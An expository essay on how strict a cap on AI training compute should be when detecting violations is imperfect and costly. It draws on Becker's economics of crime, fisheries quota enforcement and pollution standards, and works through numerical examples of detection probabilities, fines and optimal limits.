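# How strict a limit on AI training compute should be when detection is imperfect and costly

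## Why the best limit depends on what can be detected

A compute cap forbids training an artificial intelligence model with more than a set amount of computation. Its supporters want to slow the development of the most capable systems, which they expect to be the most dangerous. A regulator can set the cap at any level, but it changes what developers do only if those who want to exceed it expect to be caught, and catching them takes inspectors, access to data centres and money.

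How low the cap should be therefore depends partly on detection. If violators become harder or more expensive to find, it may be best to raise the cap, because a strict limit that nobody can enforce burdens honest developers and stops no one else. It may instead be best to lower the cap, to leave a margin for undetected cheating, or to keep it the same and increase the enforcement budget. Fisheries managers, pollution regulators and arms control negotiators have long faced versions of this choice, and the answer depends on assumptions that are easy to leave unstated.

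### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; by that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore take 5,000 such chips more than ten weeks, and longer in practice, since chips rarely reach their rated speed. A project of that size needs a building and a power supply, which an inspector can look for.

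Regulators want to prevent harm, but they cannot measure it before it happens, so they use training compute as a proxy. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in which models trained with more compute make predictions with lower error. Models with lower error tend to be better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Heim and Koessler stress that each of these relationships is imprecise, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

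They still defend compute as the measure, mostly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data. A company that rents out chips can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. And a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same algorithms generally ends up with a weaker model, so compute is harder to game than a test score. A limit on capability would track danger better, but inspectors would need access to the model and could test it only once it existed.

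Training compute is the weakest proxy where developers can increase capability by other means. One is to use more inference, the computation a trained model uses each time it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons at length before replying. Another is to keep improving a model after it has been trained. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, though fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower task) usually adds only about 1 percent to the compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given capability requires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker's conclusion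 that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Even a very low limit would leave compute a poor proxy for danger. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute that several harmful campaigns would need with the compute behind ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, filtering spam and transcribing customer calls. Limits low enough to block the campaigns would significantly disrupt the ordinary work. A limit can therefore target only the dangers that come with scale, and other rules have to deal with the rest.

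Researchers disagree about whether that is good enough. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some favour compute thresholds if regulators execute them well, some would avoid them altogether, and some accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to the actual risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes the last position, accepting that outsiders may be able to verify compute but advising against using it alone.

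### Caps and reporting thresholds

Much of this argument concerns reporting thresholds, which are milder than a cap. A developer may train a model with more compute than the threshold, but must then notify the authorities or meet other duties. The thresholds in existing law are of this kind. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra obligations unless it can show that the presumption is wrong.

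Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an "initial filter" of this sort. They argue that a crude measure should trigger light, reversible requirements, while burdensome, irreversible ones should depend on better evidence, such as tests of what the model can do. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork and evaluations. They add that, other things equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. A cap fits badly with this advice because it uses the crudest measure to impose the least reversible requirement, a prohibition.

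The case for limiting compute anyway is that evaluations cannot detect failures nobody has thought of, an objection raised in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that argues for an international mechanism to pause AI development. Authorities can act on the amount of compute before the model exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the compute of pre-training, the long main phase of training, "a highly imperfect proxy for risk". It still builds its verification schemes mainly around pre-training, partly because that phase tends to need the most compute and is therefore easier to monitor. Detectability has thus already influenced the choice of what to limit, before anyone sets a threshold.

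Developers also have different reasons to cheat on a reporting threshold than on a cap. An unreported run, meaning a training run above the threshold or cap that its developer does not declare, saves the developer some trouble and delay under a reporting threshold. Under a cap, it gives the developer a model it could not lawfully have.

### If enforcement were free

A regulator who could detect every violation at no cost should lower the cap until the benefit lost by forbidding one more unit of compute equals the harm avoided. Each time the cap is lowered, society loses what the forbidden models would have contributed but avoids the harm they would have done. If one step loses 4 units of benefit and avoids 9 units of expected harm, the regulator should take it. If the next step would lose 6 and avoid 6, the cap has reached its best level.

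In the ordinary economics of pollution, a regulator restricts an activity until the harm to others from a little more of it equals the private gain. If the harm exceeds the gain at every level, the best amount of the activity is zero. Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974) derives this rule as the special case of law enforcement in which catching and punishing offenders costs nothing. A cap is loose or strict relative to the level a regulator would choose if enforcement were free and perfect. The dispute is over whether, and in which direction, real enforcement should move the cap from that level.

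### When a developer complies

Becker starts from the premise that "obedience to law is not taken for granted". In his account, a person breaks the law when the expected payoff from doing so is higher than that from the best lawful use of the same time and resources. Let *p* be the detection probability, the chance that a given violation is found and proved. A developer who cares only about the average outcome then complies when the gain from violating is smaller than the expected penalty, which is *p* times the penalty.

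Take a developer who would gain 30 by training above the cap and who faces a penalty of 100. At *p* = 0.2 the expected penalty is 20, and the run goes ahead. Only when *p* reaches 0.3 does the expected penalty match the gain, and anything above that deters. (The rule assumes that the developer keeps the gain even after getting caught, as it might if it had already sold the model or copied it elsewhere. If the authorities could seize the gain as well, a *p* of about 0.23 would be enough.)

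A lower cap forbids more training, so a developer gains more by breaking it. If a stricter cap raises that gain from 30 to 50, the probability of detection *p* must rise from 0.3 to 0.5 for the same penalty to deter violations. If each added point of probability costs the same, enforcement costs two thirds more.

A lower limit may also make violations harder to detect. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training limit works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models trained below the limit are not dangerous. A higher limit makes the first condition easier to meet, because only conspicuous facilities can exceed it, but makes the second harder to meet. If developers learn to spread a training run over many small clusters, regulators can monitor smaller clusters too, but the paper warns that tracking then becomes more difficult and more intrusive.

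Becker asked what should happen when enforcement gets more expensive, and his answer depends on which cost rises. If raising the detection probability becomes more expensive, the best *p* falls, a higher penalty only partly compensates, and society tolerates more offences. If instead each additional offence becomes more expensive to process, preventing offences saves more public money, so the best policy raises both *p* and the penalty, and fewer offences occur. Even in this early model, then, more expensive enforcement can lead to either more or fewer offences. Becker took the law as given and adjusted only detection and punishment. Someone setting a compute cap also chooses where the offence begins, which is the choice at issue here.

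### Why a bigger fine is not enough

A regulator could seemingly avoid most of the cost of detection by raising the fine. Detection uses up people and equipment, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. If deterrence depends only on the probability of detection multiplied by the fine, the cheapest policy is a tiny probability with an enormous fine. In the example, a fine of 3,000 would deter at *p* = 0.01, and the regulator would need far fewer inspectors. Becker draws this conclusion for offenders who are indifferent to risk or averse to it. He thought similar reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished offenders harshly but caught few of them.

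Bankruptcy is the first limit on using larger fines to make up for a lower chance of detection. A developer cannot pay more than it owns, so if its assets are worth 150, a fine of 3,000 deters no better than a fine of 150, and *p* cannot fall below 0.2. Prison terms for executives could add to the threat, but Becker counts imprisonment as costing society more than it costs the prisoner, whereas a fine is a transfer.

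Courts are another obstacle to replacing detection with high fines. Becker concedes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe, in which case a higher fine makes conviction less likely. He also reports that the likelihood of conviction usually had more effect on American felonies than the size of the punishment did. In his theory, that pattern means offenders like risk, and near-zero detection is no longer the best policy for such offenders. It is unclear whether AI companies also like risk.

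Fines may not work against governments, because no court can reliably collect a penalty from a state that trains past an agreed cap. *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* (2006), which deals with environmental agreements, surveys the traditional substitutes, including reprisals, reciprocal action and sanctions on a state's membership. It attributes much of the difficulty to enforcement being a public good, because every party benefits from it but would prefer that another do the enforcing. Reciprocal action looks especially unattractive for compute, since other states would respond to one dangerous training run with more of them.

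States mostly keep their treaties, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the finding that they have done so with little enforcement. That record is reassuring about a compute cap only if those treaties required states to do something hard, because a cap that stops a country's leading developers from building their next model is demanding.

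The last problem is false accusations, which do more harm when fines are large. Inspectors who infer a hidden run from indirect signs will sometimes accuse a developer who stayed below the cap. If this happens to 5 percent of compliant developers, they face an expected penalty too, so deterrence depends on how much more likely violators are to be penalized. With a penalty of 100, the chance of catching a violator then has to reach 0.35 rather than 0.3. With a fine of 3,000, a compliant developer faces an expected loss of 150, five times the 30 that a violator stood to gain. Firms might respond by staying far below the cap or leaving the field.

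### What counts as the best cap

Since fines cannot replace detection, the cost of detection belongs in the calculation. In the economic sense, the best cap *c* maximises *B*(*c*) − *H*(*c*) − *kp*, where *B* is the benefit of the training that takes place, *H* is the expected harm, including harm from undetected violations, *p* is the probability of detection, and *k* is the cost of raising *p*, per unit of probability. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, writes that because both crime and fighting it are costly, there is an "optimal amount of crime". The best compute cap may therefore leave some unreported runs undiscovered.

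That conclusion is easier to accept for shoplifting than for an event that could kill a great many people. One reason for doubt is that the harm from AI is hard to estimate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that analysts can quantify risk in aviation from past accidents and known kinds of failure, whereas advanced AI systems are new, opaque and changing quickly. Without a figure for the harm, the subtraction is of little use, even if the method is sound. Heim and Koessler, who are far from advocating a pause, also see high uncertainty about the risk at different amounts of compute. Even the official crime estimates Becker used were incomplete, because they valued a murder at the victim's lost earnings and left out the value society places on life itself.

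One response is to leave catastrophe out of the calculation. The regulator identifies a level of compute thought to be dangerous, sets the cap some distance below it (the safety margin), and looks for the cheapest way to enforce the cap. If detection becomes more expensive, that is a reason to increase the budget or widen the margin, but never to loosen the cap. The alternative is to include catastrophe and guess its probability. A loss of 100,000 with a probability of one in a thousand is an expected loss of 100, which would justify a great deal of enforcement against a gain of 30. At one in a hundred thousand, the expected loss is 1 and hardly matters. An aviation regulator could use decades of crash records to choose between two such probabilities, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI.

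## Fishing quotas when patrols cost money

A fisheries regulator faces much the same choice as someone setting a compute cap, but with quantities that are easier to measure: the fish stock, the yearly catch, the fine for exceeding the quota and the cost of patrols. In the 1980s, fisheries economists concluded that when enforcement costs money, the regulator should allow a larger catch, and accept a smaller stock, than would be best if patrols were free. That result depends on how the fines work and who pays for the patrols, and later models of fishing reach different conclusions.

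### Open access

Open access means anyone may use a resource without limit or fee. If fishing in open-access waters is profitable, more boats arrive. Each one leaves fewer fish for the others, so crews spend more time and fuel on every fish they land. Boats stop arriving only when the revenue from fishing no longer exceeds its costs, and by then the stock is small. A smaller fleet might land more fish for less money, but no skipper gains by holding back, because another boat will take the fish he leaves.

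Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced most of what people call depletion or overexploitation to this absence of profit. In his terms, the sea yields no economic rent, meaning income beyond the cost of labour and equipment. The term "common property" in his title can mislead, because the damage comes from leaving access open. Bishop points out that institutions based on common ownership have often managed resources well.

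A quota limits the catch, and regulators often divide it among boats, but skippers are still tempted to exceed their shares. As Hannesson (2008) explains in *When is fish quota enforcement worth while?*, a skipper who does so keeps the whole gain, while most of the future loss from a smaller stock falls on other boats. Arnason (2013) calls quotas and similar measures "merely words on paper" and regards their enforcement as the real management of a fishery.

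### Choosing the quota and the patrols together

Sutinen and Andersen's 1985 article *The Economics of Fisheries Law Enforcement* was, as far as Hannesson knows, the first to apply Becker's theory of crime to fishing. It counted the cost of holding boats to a catch limit, which the usual advice to pick the most valuable catch had ignored. Once that cost is counted, the best catch and the best amount of enforcement have to be calculated together. *Fisheries enforcement with a stochastic response function* (Arnason 2007) sets out a simple version of this reasoning.

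Start with the fisher. A boat has landed its quota, and the skipper is deciding whether to go on. One more fish would bring in its price, less the cost of catching it. It would also carry the expected penalty from Becker's rule, charged here on each illegal fish. The skipper continues until

profit on the last illegal fish = *p* × fine per fish.

The skipper makes less profit on each extra fish, because the boat has to work longer or travel further to catch it. More patrols or a higher fine therefore make the skipper stop sooner.

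In practice *p* combines several probabilities. *Enforcement of the MFCMA*, Sutinen's assessment of the main American fisheries law, follows a violation from detection through prosecution to conviction. It reports a Canadian survey in which fishermen mostly put the chance of detection below 0.1. The chance of prosecution once detected, and of conviction once prosecuted, was about 0.8 each, so a violator's overall chance of conviction was roughly 0.06. The survey also found that the expected gain from cheating exceeded the expected penalty in most cases.

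The regulator has to look further ahead than the skipper. A fish left in the sea will grow and breed, and it makes the remaining fish easier to catch. Economists call the value of leaving it there its shadow price. If patrols were free, the regulator would allow fishing until the profit on the last fish equalled that price. When patrols cost money, the regulator must subtract the cost of preventing the last fish from being caught:

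profit on the last fish = shadow price − cost of preventing its capture.

Suppose that a fish is worth 6 if left in the sea and 5.5 to the skipper who catches it, and that the extra patrols needed to stop him would cost 1. Protecting the fish would gain society 0.5 but cost it 1, so the regulator should let him take it. When there are many such fish, the best catch is larger, and the best stock smaller, than if enforcement cost nothing. The regulator leaves fines out of this calculation because they only transfer money from one party to another.

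In this model the regulator allows a larger actual catch, which may differ from the announced quota. A skipper who is over the quota and pays a fixed fine per fish stops at the same catch whatever the quota is. Arnason even advises against full compliance, because once everyone obeys, extra patrols have no visible effect and officials cannot tell whether they are overspending.

### A worked fishery

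The numbers in this example are invented. Let *X* be the stock of fish, which can grow to at most 100. Each year it grows by 0.5*X*(1 − *X*/100). The catch is 0.01 × effort × *X*, where effort could be measured in days at sea. A day's fishing therefore brings in more when fish are plentiful. A fish sells for 10 and a unit of effort costs 2, so catching one fish costs 2/(0.01*X*), or 200/*X*.

Under open access, boats keep arriving until the cost of catching a unit of fish reaches the price of 10, which happens at a stock of 20. The stock then grows by 8 a year, and the boats catch all 8 with 40 units of effort. Their revenue of 80 equals their costs, so they make no profit.

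Now let the regulator enforce a quota for free. With the catch held equal to growth, so that the stock stays constant, yearly profit is

(10 − 200/*X*) × 0.5*X*(1 − *X*/100) = 5(*X* − 20)(1 − *X*/100).

Profit is highest, at 80, when the stock is 60 and the catch is 12. The fleet catches 50% more fish than it did under open access, with half the effort.

The quota also makes cheating attractive. At a stock of 20 an extra fish earned nothing. At 60 it costs only 3.33 to catch and earns 6.67. If the fine is 20 per illegal fish, the regulator needs a *p* of one third to deter illegal fishing, and at any other stock the required probability is

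*p* = (10 − 200/*X*)/20 = 0.5 − 10/*X*.

A larger stock needs more patrols because each illegal fish is more profitable. If patrols cost *k* × *p*, the regulator chooses the stock that leaves the most profit after paying for them:

| Patrol cost *k* | Best stock | Yearly catch | *p* | Fishing profit | Patrol bill | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 12.0 | 0.33 | 80.0 | 0 | 80.0 |
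| 100 | 57 | 12.3 | 0.32 | 79.5 | 32.4 | 47.1 |
| 200 | 53 | 12.5 | 0.31 | 77.4 | 62.1 | 15.3 |
| 250 | 50 | 12.5 | 0.30 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0 |

As Sutinen and Andersen's reasoning predicts, the best stock falls as patrols become more expensive, but only slightly. At *k* = 200, a regulator who kept the stock at 60 would have 13.3 left over, only 2 less than under the best policy. Almost all of the loss comes from the cost of patrols, which the regulator can do little to reduce by changing the quota.

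No quota is worth enforcing once *k* exceeds 250. Patrols pay for themselves only if the fine per fish multiplied by the whole catch exceeds *k*. The fine is 20 and the largest sustainable catch is 12.5, so that product is at most 250. As detection costs rise, the best quota loosens only slightly until *k* reaches 250, and then the best policy switches abruptly to no enforcement. Boats enter, and the stock falls from 50 to 20.

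The regulator also cannot save money by cutting the quota and leaving the patrols as they are. At a *p* of 0.31, the expected fine is about 6.2 per fish. If a smaller quota let the stock rise above 53, illegal boats would earn more than that per fish, and they would catch the fish that the cut was meant to leave in the sea.

The enforcement costs in the table are plausible. Sutinen estimates that the US Coast Guard spent about $80 million in 1985 enforcing fisheries law on foreign vessels, while those vessels paid $41.5 million in fees. He reasons that unless American producers and consumers gained nearly $40 million in other ways, the fees were too low, the enforcement was excessive, or both.

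### How the fine changes the answer

In Hannesson's model, unlike Sutinen and Andersen's, the best quota does not depend on the cost of enforcement. He assumes that a boat pays the same fine however much it overfishes, and that the regulator can always find some combination of patrols and fine that makes every boat comply. The regulator can then choose the quota on biological and commercial grounds and look separately for the cheapest way to enforce it.

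Raising the fine in the example fishery from 20 to 200 per fish has nearly this effect. At *k* = 200, the best stock is then 59.4, just below the free-enforcement level of 60, and the cost of patrols falls from 62 to less than 7. The quota barely changes because the higher fine deters illegal fishing with fewer patrols.

Courts might not impose such fines. Hannesson calculates what would deter a fleet able to exceed its quotas by 25 percent, measuring money in thousands of tonnes of fish. If the authorities detect 10 percent of overfishing, enforcement raises the fishery's profit by 11 percent, but the fine has to be 1,600, more than four times the fishery's yearly profit of about 360. At 40 percent detection, a fine of 400 is enough, but the patrols cost so much that profit falls by 3.5 percent. In the serious Norwegian court cases he found, firms that had falsified their logbooks paid between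 40 and 150 percent of the value of the landed fish.

American law had a similar gap. Sutinen cites a calculation that, with a 10 percent chance of detection, deterring an illegal gain of $5,000 would take a penalty of about $156,000 if the case was settled, but the maximum civil fine was $25,000 per day of violation. When fines are this far below the level needed to deter violations, patrols have to make up the difference, and the argument for a larger catch applies again.

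In theory, a third kind of fine reverses the result. Hatcher and Nøstbakken, in *Quota setting and enforcement choice in a shared fishery*, assume that the penalty depends on the percentage by which a fleet exceeds its quota, so an extra tonne counts as a larger violation when the quota is smaller. Cutting the quota therefore raises the fine for each illegal tonne, and the regulator can patrol less. The cheapest policy is to set a very low quota and enforce it lightly, so that fleets exceed it by a wide margin and catch roughly what the regulator wanted.

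In the simulation, if enforcement were free, the fleets would catch 11,000 tonnes from a stock of 39,750, and the fishery would be worth €18.2 million a year. With a quota of 9,000 tonnes and the best level of costly patrols, the fleets catch 10,840 tonnes and the fishery is worth €10.2 million after paying for enforcement. Lowering the quota to 7,000 tonnes raises the value to €11.9 million, although the fleets exceed the quota by 57 percent. In the most extreme case, the quota is 130 tonnes, the catch is 10,020 tonnes and the fishery is worth €17.6 million, almost as much as with free enforcement.

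Hatcher and Nøstbakken know of no regulator who does this. They think the reasons are mostly political, but suggest that avoiding the policy may also be sensible. People obey quotas partly because they think the rules are legitimate, and a limit that officials expect everyone to break could destroy that belief. It would also be odd to call the policy strict, because the official limit is tighter than under free enforcement but the limit in practice is looser. With quotas of 9,000 and 7,000 tonnes, the stock settles at 30,030 and 32,610, well below its level under free enforcement.

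An agency may also struggle to keep a low quota in place. Da Rocha, Villasante and Trelles González observe that approved quotas are generally higher than scientists propose, and that reported landings are higher still. In their model, the agency cannot commit to the penalties it announces. It wants to announce a low quota to discourage illegal fishing, but once the penalties are due, it prefers to raise the quota and reduce the penalties. Fishers who expect this are less deterred by the original announcement.

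### Countries that police their own fleets

Many fish stocks cross borders, so countries agree on a total catch and each enforces its own share. Beard and Nøstbakken (2010), in *Multi-jurisdiction quota enforcement for transboundary renewable resources*, compare enforcement by two separate governments with enforcement by a single authority acting for both. Each government values its fleet's profits, dislikes seeing the total quota exceeded, and pays for its own inspectors. The single authority takes into account both countries' dislike of overfishing, while each separate government considers only its own. If the two countries are identical, each therefore enforces as though overfishing did half the damage it really does. Beard and Nøstbakken compare this to climate treaties, where countries can sign an emissions target and then enforce it weakly at home.

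(One result in that model looks like evidence against Sutinen and Andersen, because dearer enforcement leads to a larger stock in the long run. It follows from assuming that the stock grows by a fixed percentage however large it is, so that only a larger stock can sustain a larger catch. That balance is unstable. If the stock dips slightly and the catch does not fall with it, the stock keeps shrinking until it is gone.)

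Separate enforcement also affects negotiations over the total catch. Hatcher and Nøstbakken have in mind the European Union, whose members agreed fixed shares of the catch in 1983 after years of difficult talks. They have been reluctant to reopen those shares, so each year they argue about the size of the total instead. In the model, the countries that care most about compliance gain the most from a larger total, because they spend heavily on enforcement and a looser quota saves them more money. A government that asks for a looser limit may therefore intend to keep to it.

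Norway and Russia share the quota for Northeast Arctic cod almost equally. Hannesson estimates that inspectors checked about 12 percent of the Norwegian catch and that enforcement cost about 142 million kroner a year, roughly 3 percent of the value of the fish. Norwegian boats exceeded their quota by an estimated 3 to 11 percent in 2003–2005. Norwegian sources put Russian overfishing at 40 to 100 percent, much of it through transfers between ships at sea, which inspectors monitored poorly. Russia acknowledged a problem, but the two countries did not agree on its size.

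He then asks whether it makes sense for one country to enforce its quota if the other does not. If each country's long-run profit is set at 100 when both comply, a country that alone overfishes by 20 percent gets 105.8 and the other gets 90.6. If both overfish, each gets 93.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by overfishing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had complied.

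At 50 percent overfishing, however, the honest country loses by retaliating. If only one country cheats, it gets 104.4 and the honest one gets 75.3. If both cheat, they get only 67.1 each, because the extra fishing depletes the stock they share. Hannesson argues that Norway's best reply to Russian overfishing would be to stop enforcing and overfish too. His numbers support this at 20 percent overfishing, but less clearly at 50 percent. The figures above leave out enforcement, which costs the equivalent of 18,000 tonnes a year for the whole stock, or about 5 percent of the profit. Including it narrows the gap between 75.3 and 67.1 but doesn't close it.

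Norway kept enforcing its quota. He suggests this could be rational if the example helped persuade Russia to do the same, and leaves open whether that was "just wishful thinking". If Russia had enforced its quota as well as Norway did, the patrols would have been easier to justify. In his middle case for fishing costs, the patrols raise profit by about 10 percent if the fleet could otherwise overfish by 25 percent, but they lose money if it could overfish by only 10 percent.

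### Applying the model to a compute cap

The fishery translates into compute roughly as follows.

| Fishing | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Catch quota | Compute cap |
| Illegal catch | Unreported runs |
| Patrols and dockside inspections | Monitoring of data centres, chips and cloud customers |
| Entry of boats | Entry of developers |
| Fish stock | No close counterpart; perhaps society's safety from AI harm |

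The regulator's reasoning about the last fish is the part that applies best to compute caps. Suppose a training run just above the cap would cause expected harm of 50, earn its developer 30, and cost 25 in extra monitoring to prevent. Preventing it would avoid a net loss of 20 at a cost of 25, so on these numbers the cap should be higher. If the expected harm were 500, the same monitoring would be well worth its cost. Expensive detection therefore supports a looser cap only if the runs just above the cap are not very dangerous.

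Effective enforcement also increases the incentive to cheat, both in fishing and in AI training. When a quota is well enforced, more fish are left in the sea, so an illegal catch is more profitable. Similarly, a well-enforced compute cap keeps the most capable models scarce, so a developer who secretly trained one would face few competitors. A cap that works may therefore need more monitoring over time, even if the chips stay the same.

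Nøstbakken's *Quota Enforcement and Capital Investment in Natural Resource Industries* finds that tougher enforcement improves compliance directly and also gives firms less reason to invest in fishing capacity, which makes them less likely to cheat later. Similarly, a developer who expected inspectors to enforce a compute cap would have less use for a very large cluster of chips, while one who expected them to stop enforcing it might buy the chips in advance.

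The model of shared stocks is relevant if states agree on a cap but each monitors its own companies. A government that overlooks an unreported training run by a domestic developer gets much of the benefit, while people everywhere bear the risk. By Beard and Nøstbakken's reasoning, each state would monitor too little, even if they all wanted the cap to hold.

These parallels rest more on theory than on measurement. Coelho, Filipe and Ferreira (2013) write in *Modelling enforcement and compliance in fisheries* that research on fishery management has largely ignored monitoring and enforcement. Sutinen could not say how well the American system worked because nobody had measured compliance.

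### Where the comparison breaks down

A fishing quota limits the total catch, whereas a compute cap limits the size of each training run. Under a quota of 12 fish, a new boat can fish legally only if another boat gives up part of its share. Under a cap, any number of developers can train models just below the limit. A cap therefore does not restrict entry, and is more like a limit on boat size than on the fleet's total catch. If the harm depends on how many models exist as well as how large they are, a cap does not address the number of models.

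Fish stocks also regrow, which makes mistakes in setting a quota easier to correct. In the example fishery, a stock of 53 would return to 60 after about seven months without fishing, and even a stock at the open-access level of 20 would take only about three and a half years. A regulator who loosens the quota while patrols are expensive can tighten it again when they become cheaper. A compute regulator who raises the cap can lower it again for future runs, but the models trained in the meantime will still exist.

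Some fisheries do not recover, and there the case for enforcement is much stronger. The northern cod fishery collapsed in the early 1990s, and Hannesson, writing in 2008, describes the stock as still commercially extinct. He models this danger by assuming that a fish costs the same to catch however few are left, so that scarcity never drives boats away. In the most profitable version, overfishing typically wipes out the stock within a century. Preventing it would be worth about ten times what he estimates enforcement costs. (Where fishing barely pays, the same patrols lose money, because the fleet is too small to overfish often.)

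Scarcity usually protects fish. Each boat's catch leaves less for the others, and fish cost more to find as the stock shrinks, until the remaining boats no longer gain by fishing harder. This is why the open-access stock stops falling at 20 instead of zero. AI developers compete for chips, engineers and customers, but one training run does not use up a stock that the next run needs. It may even make the next run cheaper, if rivals learn from the result. Unreported runs may not become less profitable as they multiply, so a regulator who gives up on a cap cannot count on falling profits to limit them.

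Fishery regulators can also see the combined effect of violations they never detected individually, because surveys show the stock shrinking. Jensen and Vestergaard (2002) propose a tax based on the size of the stock instead of policing catches. A survey of AI models would not reveal hidden training in the same way, especially if developers kept the models for internal use.

Sutinen and Andersen's result depends most on harm being gradual. They assume each extra fish does about as much damage as the one before, so the regulator can accept a little more overfishing to spend less on patrols. That trade may not be available if harm from AI begins suddenly at some level of compute. Suppose that in the worked fishery any stock below 55 carries a risk of collapse, with an expected loss of 10 a year. At *k* = 200, the old best stock of 53 now leaves only 5.3, while a stock of 55 leaves 15.1.

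The best stock then stays at 55 for every *k* between about 150 and 280. Near the top of that range, the patrols cost more than the fishery earns but are still worth paying for, because abandoning the quota would lose even more. Here a rise in detection cost is a reason to spend more on enforcement and keep the limit unchanged, until enforcement is no longer worthwhile. This assumes that the regulator knows the danger begins at 55, and nobody has located such a level for training compute.

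Fishery inspectors also get repeated chances to catch the same offender. Hannesson notes that the 12 percent chance of inspection applies to a single trip. If inspections are random, a skipper who overfishes on ten trips has a 72 percent chance of being inspected at least once. A hidden training run may last for weeks or months and so also give monitors several chances, but the developer needs only one run to succeed.

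Finally, a trained model can be copied, unlike a fish. For the worst violations, American law lets the authorities seize the catch, the gear and the boat, which ends that boat's illegal fishing. Seizing a developer's computers does not recover a model that has already been copied elsewhere. Patrols can protect a fish stock by punishing past offenders and deterring future ones, but monitors of a compute cap need to find a dangerous run before it finishes.

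## Pollution and safety standards that some firms break

Most of the fishing models charge a fine for each illegal fish, so a skipper who is over the quota still has a reason to stop. A pollution or safety regulator may instead impose the same fine for any violation, whatever its size, so a firm that has decided to pay it gains nothing by staying close to the limit. In 1979 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser studied how to set a standard in this situation. If the regulator tightens the standard, more firms stop complying, and total pollution can rise.

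In *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, Jones (1989) summarises their advice: an agency that cannot afford to make everyone comply should usually set a looser standard than one that can. She replies that this depends on how the fine is structured, and that the penalties in American environmental laws of the time were a reason to set a stricter standard instead.

### When a stricter limit raises emissions

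A firm facing a fixed fine obeys the limit if that costs less than the expected fine. If it disobeys, it pollutes as much as it would with no limit, because the fine is the same however much it exceeds the limit. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, compares the fine to a fixed cost, which affects whether a firm enters a business but not how much it then produces.

The following example uses invented numbers. A firm gains θ(10*x* − *x*²/2) from emitting *x* units of pollution. The number θ measures how much the firm would lose by cutting back, and firms' values of θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without a limit every firm emits 10, where its gain is highest. Obeying a limit *L* therefore costs a firm

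θ(10 − *L*)²/2.

The expected fine is 8. Under a limit of 6, obeying costs a firm 8θ. Even for the firm with the highest cost (θ = 1), this is no more than the fine, so all firms obey. Under a limit of 4, obeying costs 18θ, so only firms with θ below 0.44 obey. These 44 percent emit 4 units each and the rest emit 10. Tightening the limit from 6 to 4 therefore raises average emissions from 6 to 7.3.

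Lowering the limit even slightly, from 6 to 5.9, raises average emissions. About 5 percent of firms stop complying, and each of them emits 4 units more than before, while each firm that still complies emits only 0.1 less. A complete ban would be worse than a limit of 4, because only 16 percent of firms would obey it and average emissions would reach 8.4.

If the cost of detection doubles, the same budget buys half as much of it and the expected fine falls to 4. The strictest limit that everyone obeys is then about 7.2. If the regulator keeps the limit at 6, half the firms violate it and average emissions are 8, so loosening the limit to about 7.2 would reduce pollution.

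The strictest limit that everyone obeys does not always give the lowest emissions. Suppose that half the firms have a θ of 0.2 and the other half a θ of 1, with the expected fine back at 8. Every firm would still obey a limit of 6, but a limit of 1.1 would bring average emissions down to about 5.6. The firms with a low θ would obey it, and their large cuts would outweigh the extra pollution from the firms that broke it. The regulator needs to know how many firms are close to breaking the limit, as well as how large the fine is.

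A higher fine would also solve the problem. In the original example, an expected fine of 18 would make every firm obey a limit of 4. Viscusi (2023) now favours a similar approach, in which regulators would still set standards by comparing costs and benefits but would punish violations much more heavily. But firms can protect themselves against such fines. Heyes cites evidence that large American corporations moved their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which limited what a court could collect.

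### Fines that grow with the violation

The advice to loosen the standard changes if the fine rises with the size of the violation. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, examines a fine proportional to the excess. A firm over the limit then emits the same amount wherever the regulator sets the limit, as with the skipper who pays a fixed fine per illegal fish.

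In the example, let the expected fine be 2 for each unit above the limit. A firm that violates the limit emits until θ(10 − *x*) = 2, so the firm with a θ of 1 emits 8 units whether the limit is 6, 4 or zero. A lower limit only increases its total expected fine, which is 4 under a limit of 6 and 8 under a limit of 4.

| Limit | Fixed fine: share obeying | Fixed fine: average emissions | Proportional fine: share obeying | Proportional fine: average emissions |
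|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 8.0 | 100% | 8.0 |
| 6 | 100% | 6.0 | 50% | 6.6 |
| 4 | 44% | 7.3 | 33% | 5.8 |
| 2 | 25% | 8.0 | 25% | 5.2 |
| 0 | 16% | 8.4 | 20% | 4.8 |

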